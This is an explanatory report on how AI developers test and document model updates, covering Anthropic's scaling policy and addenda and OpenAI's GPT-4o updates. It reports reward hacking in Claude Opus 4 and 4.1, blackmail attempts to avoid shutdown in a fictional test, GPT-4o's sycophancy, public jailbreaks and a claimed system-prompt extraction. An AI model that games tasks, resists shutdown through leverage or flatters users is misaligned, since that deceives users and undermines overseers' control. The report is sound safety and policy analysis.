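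For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to map out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, then test whether the model had the necessary skills. It would test versions without the usual safety training, which might otherwise hide what the model could do. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. Ideally, the work would take about a month. Even this assessment could have missed a change in how the ordinary product treated its users, because its purpose was to find the limits of the model's abilities.

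Anthropic applied the rule in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the new version met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic ran some anyway and published the results. The rule set a minimum for testing, and Anthropic separately and voluntarily chose to write an addendum.

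*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had criticised the rule as too loose because Anthropic promised only to test its models "routinely". The post argued for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. It noted that the original policy was stricter, with tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the numerical rule. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, regardless of release dates. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy does not define that phrase numerically.

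The new arrangement is better in some ways. Anthropic must now publish reports on a schedule, whereas the old rule only required it to test, and the reports cover the model's behaviour as well as its abilities. But outsiders can no longer calculate whether a particular update should have triggered an assessment. A model released just after one report might also not be covered until the next, up to six months later, unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable.

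### How small updates add up

Like Google's test, Anthropic's old rule compared each version with the last fully assessed one. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 adopts the same fourfold threshold, fully assesses the March version, and then makes four updates, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.5.

| Update | Gain over the version just before it | Gain over the last fully assessed version |
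|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Third | 1.5 times | about 3.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | about 5.1 times |

The fourth update crosses the threshold when compared with the March version, but no update comes close when compared with its immediate predecessor. The six-month condition is a useful fallback when the gains are hard to measure. If the updates came two months apart, it would trigger an assessment at the third one.

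Anthropic's current policy is weaker at catching capability gains that build up over several small updates. A system card can count as a public analysis of a model's risks, so if the company published a short card with such an analysis for each of four small updates, the baseline for comparison would rise each time. As a result, none of the four might be "significantly more capable" than the one before. The regular Risk Reports limit the problem because they have to cover every public model, including small updates.

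Effective compute is not the only quantity a developer could add up. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring the old and new versions on several broad abilities, taking the difference on each one regardless of sign, and adding the differences together:

d = |old₁ − new₁| + |old₂ − new₂| + … + |oldₙ − newₙ|

If one update raises a model's reasoning score by 2 points and the next raises it by 3, the distance from the original is 5, the same as the two steps combined. The authors prefer this to looking only at the largest single change, which would record just 2 points for a model that had gained 2 points on each of four abilities. The sum can also miss changes, since an increase followed by an equal decrease leaves a distance of zero. The authors leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

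They also acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave the method to future work. In the meantime, a developer can check for gradual changes in behaviour by keeping the refusal and honesty test results from the last fully assessed version and comparing every later version's results with them.

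### Four changes under three rules

The differences between the rules are clearest in specific cases. Suppose that Heron 2 is large enough to fall under both the Californian and the European rules, and that its developer has signed the EU Code and adopted Anthropic's 2025 rule. In every case but the fourth, the last full assessment was two months ago.

In the first case, the developer edits the system prompt so that the chat product gives shorter answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues class better prompting as a change to the system around the model. On that view, the edit doesn't create a modified version of the model, so California's law wouldn't cover it. The EU's Measure 7.6 is broader, but asking for shorter answers would hardly undermine the developer's reasons for accepting severe risks. Anthropic's rule would count better prompting among the improvements that accumulate over six months,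 and two months isn't enough.

Next, the developer retrains the model to sound friendlier, this time changing its weights. California leaves the decision to the developer's framework, and a test based on ability, such as Google's, would not require a new report. Measure 7.6 covers changes in a model's tendencies, so the developer would have to consider whether the friendlier model was, for example, easier to talk into helping with a weapon. If it wasn't, no new report would be due. Anthropic's rule wouldn't apply, because the model is no more capable. An update that made the model flatter people in distress might therefore require no new report under any of the three rules.

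In the third case, the developer trains the model to control a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Under a Californian framework, this would probably count as a substantial modification if the new skill made cyberattacks easier. It is a material change in the model's means of acting under Measure 7.6, so the developer would probably have to update its report before release. Anthropic's rule, however, wouldn't automatically require a full assessment. The model might do only slightly better on the automated tests even though it could do far more in the world, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether a full assessment was needed.

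In the last case, a routine retrain seven months after the full assessment leaves the benchmark scores flat. California and the EU would probably require nothing, but Anthropic's rule would require another full assessment simply because more than six months of improvements had accumulated.

| Change to Heron 2 | California: new public report? | EU Measure 7.6: updated report to the AI Office? | Anthropic's 2025 rule: full assessment? |
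|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers through the system prompt | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No |
| Retraining for a friendlier tone | Depends on the developer's framework | Only if the change materially affects severe risks | No |
| Retraining with computer control | Probably | Probably | Not automatically |
| Routine retrain with flat scores, after seven months | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

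A calendar limit can be worthwhile even in the fourth case, because flat scores can hide changes in a model's answers. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly. The new version could still get 10 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong. If the 10 newly wrong answers are all about drug doses, the update is a serious regression for a hospital.

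Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a way to measure this. Two unrelated models that were each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The two versions of Heron 2 agree on 80%. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible, (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), which gives 0.375 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That would be surprisingly low for a routine retrain. A refined version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. Pacchiardi and colleagues think broad ability profiles are a better basis for deciding whether a model is legally new, but the question-by-question comparison is more useful for a customer who relies on particular answers.

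### An order of questions

A developer can decide what to test and publish by answering these questions in order, and an outsider can use them afterwards to judge the decision.

1. Does a law, the EU Code or the developer's own framework require a report? If so, that report is the minimum, and the remaining questions determine what else to test and publish.
2. Is the update an urgent repair of a harmful fault? If the law allows it, release the repair after quick checks, explain it in a release note, and give a date for the full results.
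3. Did the weights change? If so, rerun a short standard set of safety tests, even if the only purpose was to compress the model and make it cheaper to run, since compression can alter behaviour too. If only the prompt, tools, filters or thinking time changed, test whatever the change could affect.
4. Can the model now do something relevant to severe risk that it couldn't do at the last full assessment? If so, repeat the full assessment for the risks concerned and publish at least an addendum.
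5. Has any safety result moved, by more than chance would explain, since the last fully assessed version? If so, publish an addendum with the old and new figures, even if the model is no more capable.
6. Have six months passed since the last full assessment, or have small gains added up to the threshold? If so, carry out a new one and publish the results.
7. How much of the existing card is still accurate? An addendum is enough if readers need to replace only a few results. If the update overturns most of the results or the main argument for the model's safety, write a new card.

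If nothing on the list requires a card or an addendum, a release note is enough, as long as it identifies the new version and names the tests the developer repeated. The prompt edit for shorter answers would normally need only a release note. So would the friendlier model, unless the standard tests, which should include one for flattery, showed a difference. Computer control would need at least an addendum, and so would the routine retrain after seven months. Even if the full assessment of the retrained model found nothing new, customers would otherwise have no way of knowing it had been done.

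## Writing an addendum: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1

Between June 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic published three addenda, covering the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an upgraded version that could operate a computer, and Claude Opus 4.1. None of these models met the company's threshold for a full assessment, so Anthropic had to decide for itself which tests to repeat and how much to publish. It got better at this over time, and someone writing an addendum can learn from both the gaps in the earlier documents and the later improvements.

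### The June 2024 addendum

Anthropic did not write a new card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family", according to the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, and that family already had a card. This reason concerns which family the model belongs to rather than the size of the change, which was large enough that Anthropic could easily have justified a new card. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, while Claude 3 Opus, until then the company's most capable model, solved 38%.

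Anthropic's policy required the full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's increase over Claude 3 Opus, the last model to undergo those tests, was smaller than that. Anthropic still tested whether the model could help with weapons, hack or work unsupervised. It wanted to improve its methods before it had more capable models to test, and it had made voluntary international commitments to targeted testing before any major release.

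The addendum explains how Anthropic ran these tests better than it explains the results. Staff set numerical thresholds in advance, leaving a safety margin before the level at which the policy would require stricter safeguards. If the model had crossed one, outside experts, the people in charge of the tests and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have met to decide whether to test further or strengthen the protections. Because safety training could hide the model's abilities, staff also used internal techniques to get answers without refusals. They warned that the model might still have hedged and so scored too low.

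Anthropic published its conclusion that the model had not exceeded the thresholds, but not the thresholds themselves or the scores. When the next version came out, readers had no earlier figures to compare it with.

### October 2024: a new ability under the same name

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* covers the upgrade and a smaller new model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and lists the old and new Sonnet's scores side by side.

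The largest gain was in programming, where the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. In this benchmark, a model works on real problems from open-source projects. It can edit and run the code, and its solution is then checked with tests it hasn't seen. In simulated customer service for an airline, the share of cases solved rose from 36.0% to 46.0%. Few scores fell. The score for understanding documents went from 95.2% to 94.2%, and Anthropic did not mention this in the text.

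The upgraded model could also control a computer from screenshots. On OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks in desktop and web applications, it succeeded 14.9% of the time when it could take 15 steps and 22% when it could take 50. People succeed about 72% of the time. The addendum has no earlier score to set beside these, so Anthropic had to assess the risk in another way. It asked whether computer use made its existing tests for severe risks inadequate, and gave its reasoning for each risk:

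- For weapons, controlling a screen would add little unless the model also had the dangerous knowledge and skills, which the existing tests already measured.
- For cyberattacks, a novice could now have the model run hacking scripts by pointing and clicking, but someone who needed that much help probably lacked the knowledge to be an extreme threat.
- For autonomy, the skill that mattered was software engineering, which doesn't depend on using a mouse.

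Any developer adding a tool or a skill could copy this method. The argument is short, but readers can dispute each step, which they couldn't do if they were given only the conclusion. Anthropic also limited the conclusion to "this level of capability", so it would have to repeat the assessment once the model became good at the task.

Staff then looked for more ordinary abuses by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking the model to find its failures. They identified mass account creation, mass content distribution, evasion of age checks and abusive form filling, and judged none of these risks imminent. Because hidden instructions might hijack the model, Anthropic advised customers to run it in a separate virtual machine, keep sensitive data away from it, restrict its internet access and have a person supervise sensitive tasks.

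The refusal results were mixed. Anthropic measured refusals with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and XSTest, a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too readily.

| Test | June version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals of toxic WildChat prompts (higher is better) | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Wrong refusals of harmless WildChat prompts (lower is better) | 11.0% | 5.3% |
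| Wrong refusals on XSTest (lower is better) | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The model had become less likely to refuse both toxic and harmless WildChat prompts, but more likely to refuse harmless ones on XSTest. The addendum doesn't give the number of prompts, but all six scores it lists for the toxic prompts are multiples of 0.4%, as they would be if Anthropic had used 250. If so, the June version failed to refuse 9 toxic prompts and the October version 27, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

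Anthropic published these figures without comment. In June, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude 3 Opus on all three measures, the company had said so in the text.

A model can respond safely to a toxic prompt without refusing, by steering the user elsewhere, which may be why the red-teaming gave a more favourable result. Anthropic's staff tried to get harmful answers in fourteen policy areas, including elections, child safety and violent extremism, and in six languages: English, Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. They found overall rates of harm similar to the June version's or slightly lower, though the model struggled with nuanced requests and with requests presented as fiction or role-play. The addendum gives no figures for this work and doesn't relate it to the refusal scores, so a customer couldn't tell whether the model had become better at redirecting users or more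 willing to comply with toxic prompts.

The addendum describes its results for the most severe risks in words, without figures. The new version showed "stronger capabilities across all domains" but did not need the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter standard in Anthropic's policy. This shows that the model had moved closer to the threshold, but not how far below it the model remained. Anthropic also called the tests "comprehensive" but wrote elsewhere that the models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol". Both statements may be accurate, but the addendum doesn't list which parts of the full protocol the company left out.

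A developer may have good reason to keep some details of weapons tests secret, but it can still publish some scores. Anthropic published many for Claude Opus 4.1 ten months later.

### What the government testers added

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release and shared their findings with Anthropic. The October addendum mentions this testing but none of the findings. The institutes published them on 19 November, four weeks after the release, in a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a longer technical report. NIST is the US standards agency that US AISI was part of.

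The most important addition concerned safeguards. The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld. The British institute also used its own jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, so the upgrade was not unusually bad. But Anthropic's addendum gives no success rate for jailbreaks, and its refusal scores could make the safeguards look much stronger than the institutes found them to be.

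The institutes also published scores for hacking, where Anthropic had reported only that the model was better at certain types of challenge. The British team gave each version ten attempts at each task. The October version solved 90% of 29 tasks that a technical person without security training might manage, and the June version solved 82%. On 14 tasks at the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, the scores were 36% and 29%, a difference of about one task. The American team used 40 public challenges, on which the upgraded model scored 32.5%, slightly below the 35% scored by the best of the other models it tested. Together, these results suggest a modest improvement.

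The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. The upgraded model did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well as the experts at reading tables. It did slightly better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it had Python and standard biology software. A developer that tests an update without tools can therefore underestimate what customers will be able to do with it. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

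Four weeks isn't long to finish a technical report of this kind, but customers can start using a model on the day it comes out. Companies that adopted the upgrade in October had to rely on Anthropic's account of its safety, and could not read until late November that public jailbreaks usually worked. Anthropic knew the institutes' initial findings before release. With the institutes' agreement, it could have included a paragraph of results in the addendum, and even without their agreement it could have told readers when to expect the full report.

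In the government report, the institutes called their findings preliminary and declined to judge whether the model was fit for release. They had tested a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might give different results.

### Two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Because the name hadn't changed, writers had to invent labels for the upgrade. Anthropic used "upgraded" in its text and "(New)" in its tables. The two institutes wrote "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (old)". The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue, put the release date in the title of its entry, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*.

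The date is the best of these, since "new" stops being accurate with the next release. The institutes also gave each version's full API name, claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Their report gives the upgrade's release date as 22 October in one place and 10 October in another, and a reader can tell from the API name that 22 October is correct.

Anthropic's addendum doesn't give the API names. A hospital that looked up how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses toxic prompts would have found 96.4% in the June document and 89.2% in the October one, both correct for a model of that name. To know which figure applied, it would have had to find out which snapshot its software used and which document covered that snapshot.

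### August 2025: Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic numbered the August 2025 update to Claude Opus 4 as 4.1, which avoided this confusion. Anthropic's safety policy required no new tests for the update, but the company ran a reduced set, mainly to look for meaningful differences from Opus 4.

One group of tests measured how the model answered individual harmful requests, in English only. The share of harmless responses rose from 97.27% (± 0.43) to 98.76% (± 0.29), so the failure rate fell by more than half. The change is unlikely to be due to chance because the ranges don't overlap. Wrong refusals of harmless requests went from 0.05% to 0.08%, well within the margin of error. Someone deploying the model in Hindi or Arabic would have had to assume the improvement carried over, even though Anthropic had tested in both languages the previous October.

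An automated audit also tested Opus 4.1's behaviour in longer conversations. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4 played the user and produced 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, starting from 290 written scenarios. Many of the scenarios were extreme, such as asking for help to acquire nuclear weapons or giving the model a chance to change its own safeguards. The conversations were scored from 1 to 10 on eight kinds of behaviour. About 25% fewer of Opus 4.1's conversations scored above 5 for cooperation with misuse.

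An audit like this takes little effort, so a developer can repeat it for every update to look for unintended side effects. But the scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so Anthropic advised readers to compare the models and ignore the absolute numbers. The audit also didn't measure flattery directly, even though OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o had come only four months earlier. Based on a reading of some of the conversations, Anthropic reported that flattery seemed about as common as before.

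Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to technically complete a task without doing what the user wanted. For example, a model might write code that prints the expected answer without solving the problem.

| Share of attempts with reward hacking | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult coding tasks, judged by a classifier | 9% | 12% |
| Difficult coding tasks, judged by hidden tests | 13% | 14% |
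| Impossible coding tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible coding tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 19% | 18% |
| First training environment | 15% | 10% |
| Second training environment | 2% | 3% |

The six figures average 18.2% for both models because a large fall in one training environment cancelled out slight rises in four of the rates. Anthropic published the separate results and warned that the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use, which is more helpful than reporting only the unchanged average. It gave no margins of error for these figures, so some of the one-point differences may be noise.

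Another test put the models in a fictional situation where blackmail was the only way to avoid being shut down. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both attempted blackmail at worrying rates, and Anthropic found no significant difference between them. The tested models were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. The addendum doesn't explain how they differed, though it probably didn't matter much.

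Anthropic used only automated tests for severe risks and published many of the scores. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard programming problems, compared with 16.6 for Opus 4. The threshold for concern was half of the problems. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, with a margin of error of 0.09. Some results were worse, including the score on one of two long virology tasks, which fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

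The company also reported that it held no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, and that it skipped one of its two sets of AI research tasks and a survey of its own staff. Government institutes did no new testing before release, because Anthropic considered their results for Opus 4 still relevant. That is reasonable for a small update if the developer has checked that the update is small, which Anthropic did with the automated tests.

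### What a good addendum contains

An addendum has to tell readers which parts of the old card they can still rely on. It should do the following:

1. Put the old and new versions' results side by side, from the same tests under the same conditions. If the developer has revised a test since the last card, it should run the old version again and say that it did.
2. Give the uncertainty. Opus 4 solved 16 of 35 hacking challenges and Opus 4.1 solved 18, which looks like progress. But with 35 challenges, the standard error of a score near one half is about √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 35), or 8.5 percentage points, and the gain is less than 6 points. The two versions may be equally good.
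3. State regressions in the text, preferably near the beginning. Readers who don't work with these tests can easily miss a lower number in a table, or fail to see that it matters.
4. List the tests that the developer ran for the old version but not for the new one, with reasons. Otherwise, readers may take a missing result for a good one.
5. Identify the exact version tested by its API name. If the released weights differ from the tested ones, the developer should explain the difference and repeat a few tests on the final version.

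The last item is a recurring difficulty because outside testing and elaborate experiments take time, and the developer may keep training the model in the meantime. Only a short set of automated tests can easily be left until the weights are final. In June 2024 the British institute tested what Anthropic called a "near-final model", and in October the two institutes tested a pre-deployment version. Anthropic had the same problem with its own blackmail test in August 2025.

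| Requirement | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new side by side | Yes for abilities and refusals, no for severe risks | Yes for most tests, including severe risks |
| Uncertainty | Only for computer use | For several tests, but not for reward hacking |
| Regressions stated | In the tables only | Yes |
| Omitted tests listed | No | Yes |
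| Exact version tested | No API name | No API name, but a discrepancy disclosed |

The Opus 4.1 addendum is clearly better, though it doesn't fully meet every requirement. It states that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed similarly on child safety, political bias, harmful uses of computer control and hidden instructions, but gives no figures. Anthropic also revised its test of harmful requests between the two releases, and the addendum doesn't confirm that the figure for Opus 4 comes from the revised test.

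The Opus 4.1 addendum is also easier to use because readers need only one other document to understand it. To understand the October 2024 results in full, readers needed both the original Claude 3 card, for an explanation of the refusal tests, and the June addendum, for the coding test. A developer that has already published two addenda to a card should probably write a new card for the next version, if only to spare readers from piecing together four documents.

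### Point releases since Opus 4.1

Anthropic has since written full cards even for modest updates. It published *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "very similar documents". In June 2026, Anthropic published *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6. By the company's account, Sonnet 5 did not advance what its models could do, so a test based only on new abilities would not have required a full card.

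California's law and the company's new safety policy both give Anthropic reasons to publish these documents. They can't be the whole explanation, because the Opus 4.5 card came out before either took effect.

A developer can publish a full card without doing full testing. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, in October 2026, it used only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, explaining that the model was not at the frontier, according to the Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its recent cards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic took much the same approach with Opus 4.1 but published a shorter document.

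The summaries are also good at reporting regressions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was better than Sonnet 5 on most tests of honesty, but Anthropic reported that it more often gave in to pressure to say something it believed was false. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to 95.64% of requests that could encourage disordered eating, slightly below Opus 5's 96.89%. Anthropic was also careful about small differences. In one test of attacks on models that operate a computer, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, a difference the company said it could not distinguish from noise.

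The most recent update is Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. They share a card, which is sensible provided that the developer makes clear which results depend on the safeguards. By contrast, when Anthropic changed only the safeguards, adjusting Fable 5's biology filters to block fewer harmless requests, it announced this in a separate post. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that post among its announcements.

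A full card puts everything in one place, but readers may struggle to find what has changed. The Fable 5 card was 319 pages long, and the Fable 5.1 card, released less than three months later, had more than 200, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads each card and writes mainly about the differences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he reported finding nothing meaningfully new in the Fable 5.2 card's section on training. One section of that card does present the risk of misaligned behaviour as a change from the previous assessment. If the whole card opened with two pages in that form, listing what had changed and what had got worse, readers would have the benefits of both an addendum and a full card.

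Mowshowitz also complained that the biology scores had risen again and that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed its next threshold. The company had left out the same information in June 2024. Without that score, readers can tell from the old and new results that a model has become more capable, but not how many more updates of that size would bring it to the threshold.

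## How GPT-4o was updated without new safety documents, and what OpenAI publishes now

While Anthropic was writing addenda for its Claude models, OpenAI was retraining GPT-4o every month or two and describing most of the changes in a paragraph or less. GPT-4o was a main model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until GPT-5 became the default in August 2025. OpenAI published a system card for it in August 2024 and an addendum in March 2025, when the model began generating images in ChatGPT. It published only release notes for changes in how the model wrote and behaved. One of those changes, in April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

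### The versions of GPT-4o

The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes and, for the API, from OpenAI's *Changelog*. The table leaves out the separate audio models.

| Date | Version | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | First release, in ChatGPT and as the API snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Card, published on 8 August 2024 |
| 6 August 2024 | API snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | API changelog entry |
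| Early August 2024 | New version in ChatGPT, and from 15 August in the API under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest | Release note of 12 August |
| 3 September 2024 | New version in ChatGPT | Release note |
| 3 October 2024 | Version trained to use canvas, in ChatGPT | Release note |
| 20 November 2024 | New version in ChatGPT, and API snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Release note and API changelog entry |
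| 29 January 2025 | New version in ChatGPT | Release note |
| March 2025 | Image generation in ChatGPT | Addendum |
| 27 March 2025 | New version in ChatGPT and under chatgpt-4o-latest | Release note |
| 24–25 April 2025 | New version in ChatGPT | Release note |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Return to the previous version in ChatGPT | Release note and two longer accounts |

OpenAI has counted five major updates to the model, but its release notes list six general updates, or seven with the canvas version, so it isn't clear which five it counted.

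Some of the updates were substantial. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the cutoff date for the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and reported better scores in mathematics and science. After that, the card had the wrong cutoff date and an outdated account of the model's abilities.

The release notes were also vague. In August 2024 a writer at Tom's Guide noticed that ChatGPT's answers felt different and reported a "secret update". OpenAI confirmed it the following week, according to Tom's Guide's *I called it! OpenAI confirms that yes, ChatGPT really did get a secret upgrade*. Digital Trends (2024) reported that the company declined to specify how the new version differed. OpenAI opened its release note with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements" and wrote that measuring and describing changes in a model's behaviour was still a research problem. That was probably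 true, but OpenAI could still have published the safety test results it already had.

In March 2025, the developer and blogger Simon Willison complained that OpenAI had announced a significant upgrade to GPT-4o in a single tweet. According to *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (Willison, 2025), the new version had just reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI's release notes have a longer entry for the same day, but neither the entry nor the tweet includes safety results. In the entry, OpenAI said it planned to offer the improvements as a dated API model "in the coming weeks", but the API changelog lists no dated text snapshot of GPT-4o after November 2024.

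This matters because the March version probably served ChatGPT users for longer than any other. OpenAI appears to have returned to it after the failure in April, and its release notes list no later retraining of GPT-4o before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Four days later, OpenAI shut down the chatgpt-4o-latest alias, which ended public API access to the ChatGPT version, so outside researchers could no longer check how it behaved.

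The August and November 2024 snapshots remain available until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of their shutdown, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In October, someone started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum objecting to the shutdown "without required notice".

### What the August 2024 card tested

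OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared 87 days after the model's release and doesn't name the snapshot it describes, so readers have to infer it from the test dates. OpenAI ran its final round of tests for severe risks before launch. METR and Apollo Research, two outside evaluation groups, tested the model after OpenAI had released the version that produced only text. Most of the text results therefore probably describe the May version or something close to it.

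It is harder to tell which version of GPT-4o the voice results describe. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested "various snapshots" between early March and late June 2024, first in an internal tool and finally in ChatGPT's iPhone app. Some tables compare an "early" GPT-4o with a "deployed" one. In one, the early model refused to identify a speaker from their voice in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the deployed model in 98%. OpenAI could have used similar tables to compare each later update with the version before it.

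OpenAI released the August API snapshot two days before the card but didn't mention the snapshot in the card. ChatGPT's new version came out the same week. OpenAI noted in the card that outside red-teaming of the API was still under way, but didn't name the snapshot being tested. The card may no longer have described ChatGPT's text model by the time it was published.

The GPT-4o system card focused mainly on voice and included no test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. It did include a related warning about emotional reliance on the model. During early testing, some people spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases seemed harmless but wanted to study emotional reliance over longer periods. Eight months later, the checks an update had to pass still didn't include a test for it.

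### How the April 2025 update passed its checks

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of the failure on 2 May 2025. Before launching an update, OpenAI put it through these checks:

- Automated tests on stored questions measured mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, to judge whether it was helpful and respectful. They informally called these trials "vibe checks".
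- Safety tests could block the launch. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Tests of invented facts and deception mostly tracked overall progress and didn't block launches.
- If a model might be among the most capable, OpenAI also tested it for severe risks and red-teamed it.
- In a final A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

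The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published its real reward weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69, so training still favours honesty. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The preference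 reverses when ratings exceed one third of the total, and a second change that slightly favoured agreement would lower that threshold.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. The company decided to rely on the positive results rather than the testers' impressions.

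The choice is understandable, but the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then used users' approval to decide whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the test. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement didn't depend on the ratings or the existing tests. Willison, who praised the detail of OpenAI's account, considered overruling the testers the biggest mistake.

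### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its release note that day described subtle changes that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI published no new benchmark scores, and developers could not yet use the version through the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

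Over the weekend, users posted many examples of the model's exaggerated praise on social media. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Staff monitored early usage for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

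The system prompt may have contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy as well as helped to fix it. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts used before and after the change. In his version, the old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI attributes the fault to training and mentions the prompt only as a quick fix. If the extracts were genuine, testing the model without its system prompt could have understated how sycophantic ChatGPT would be.

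### Whether an addendum would have caught the fault

A typical addendum would probably have made the update seem safe, because it would have reported the tests OpenAI ran, and their results looked good. A hospital comparing refusal rates for the March and April versions would not have learned whether the model agreed with patients too readily.

One way a fuller document might have helped is by describing the change in training. OpenAI knew that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and outside researchers had been studying the same problem, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, who had co-written a paper on sycophancy. If OpenAI had announced a new reward based on users' ratings, these researchers would have had an obvious reason to ask whether it made the model more sycophantic. The person writing the announcement might have asked too, although OpenAI's staff already knew about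 the change and launched anyway.

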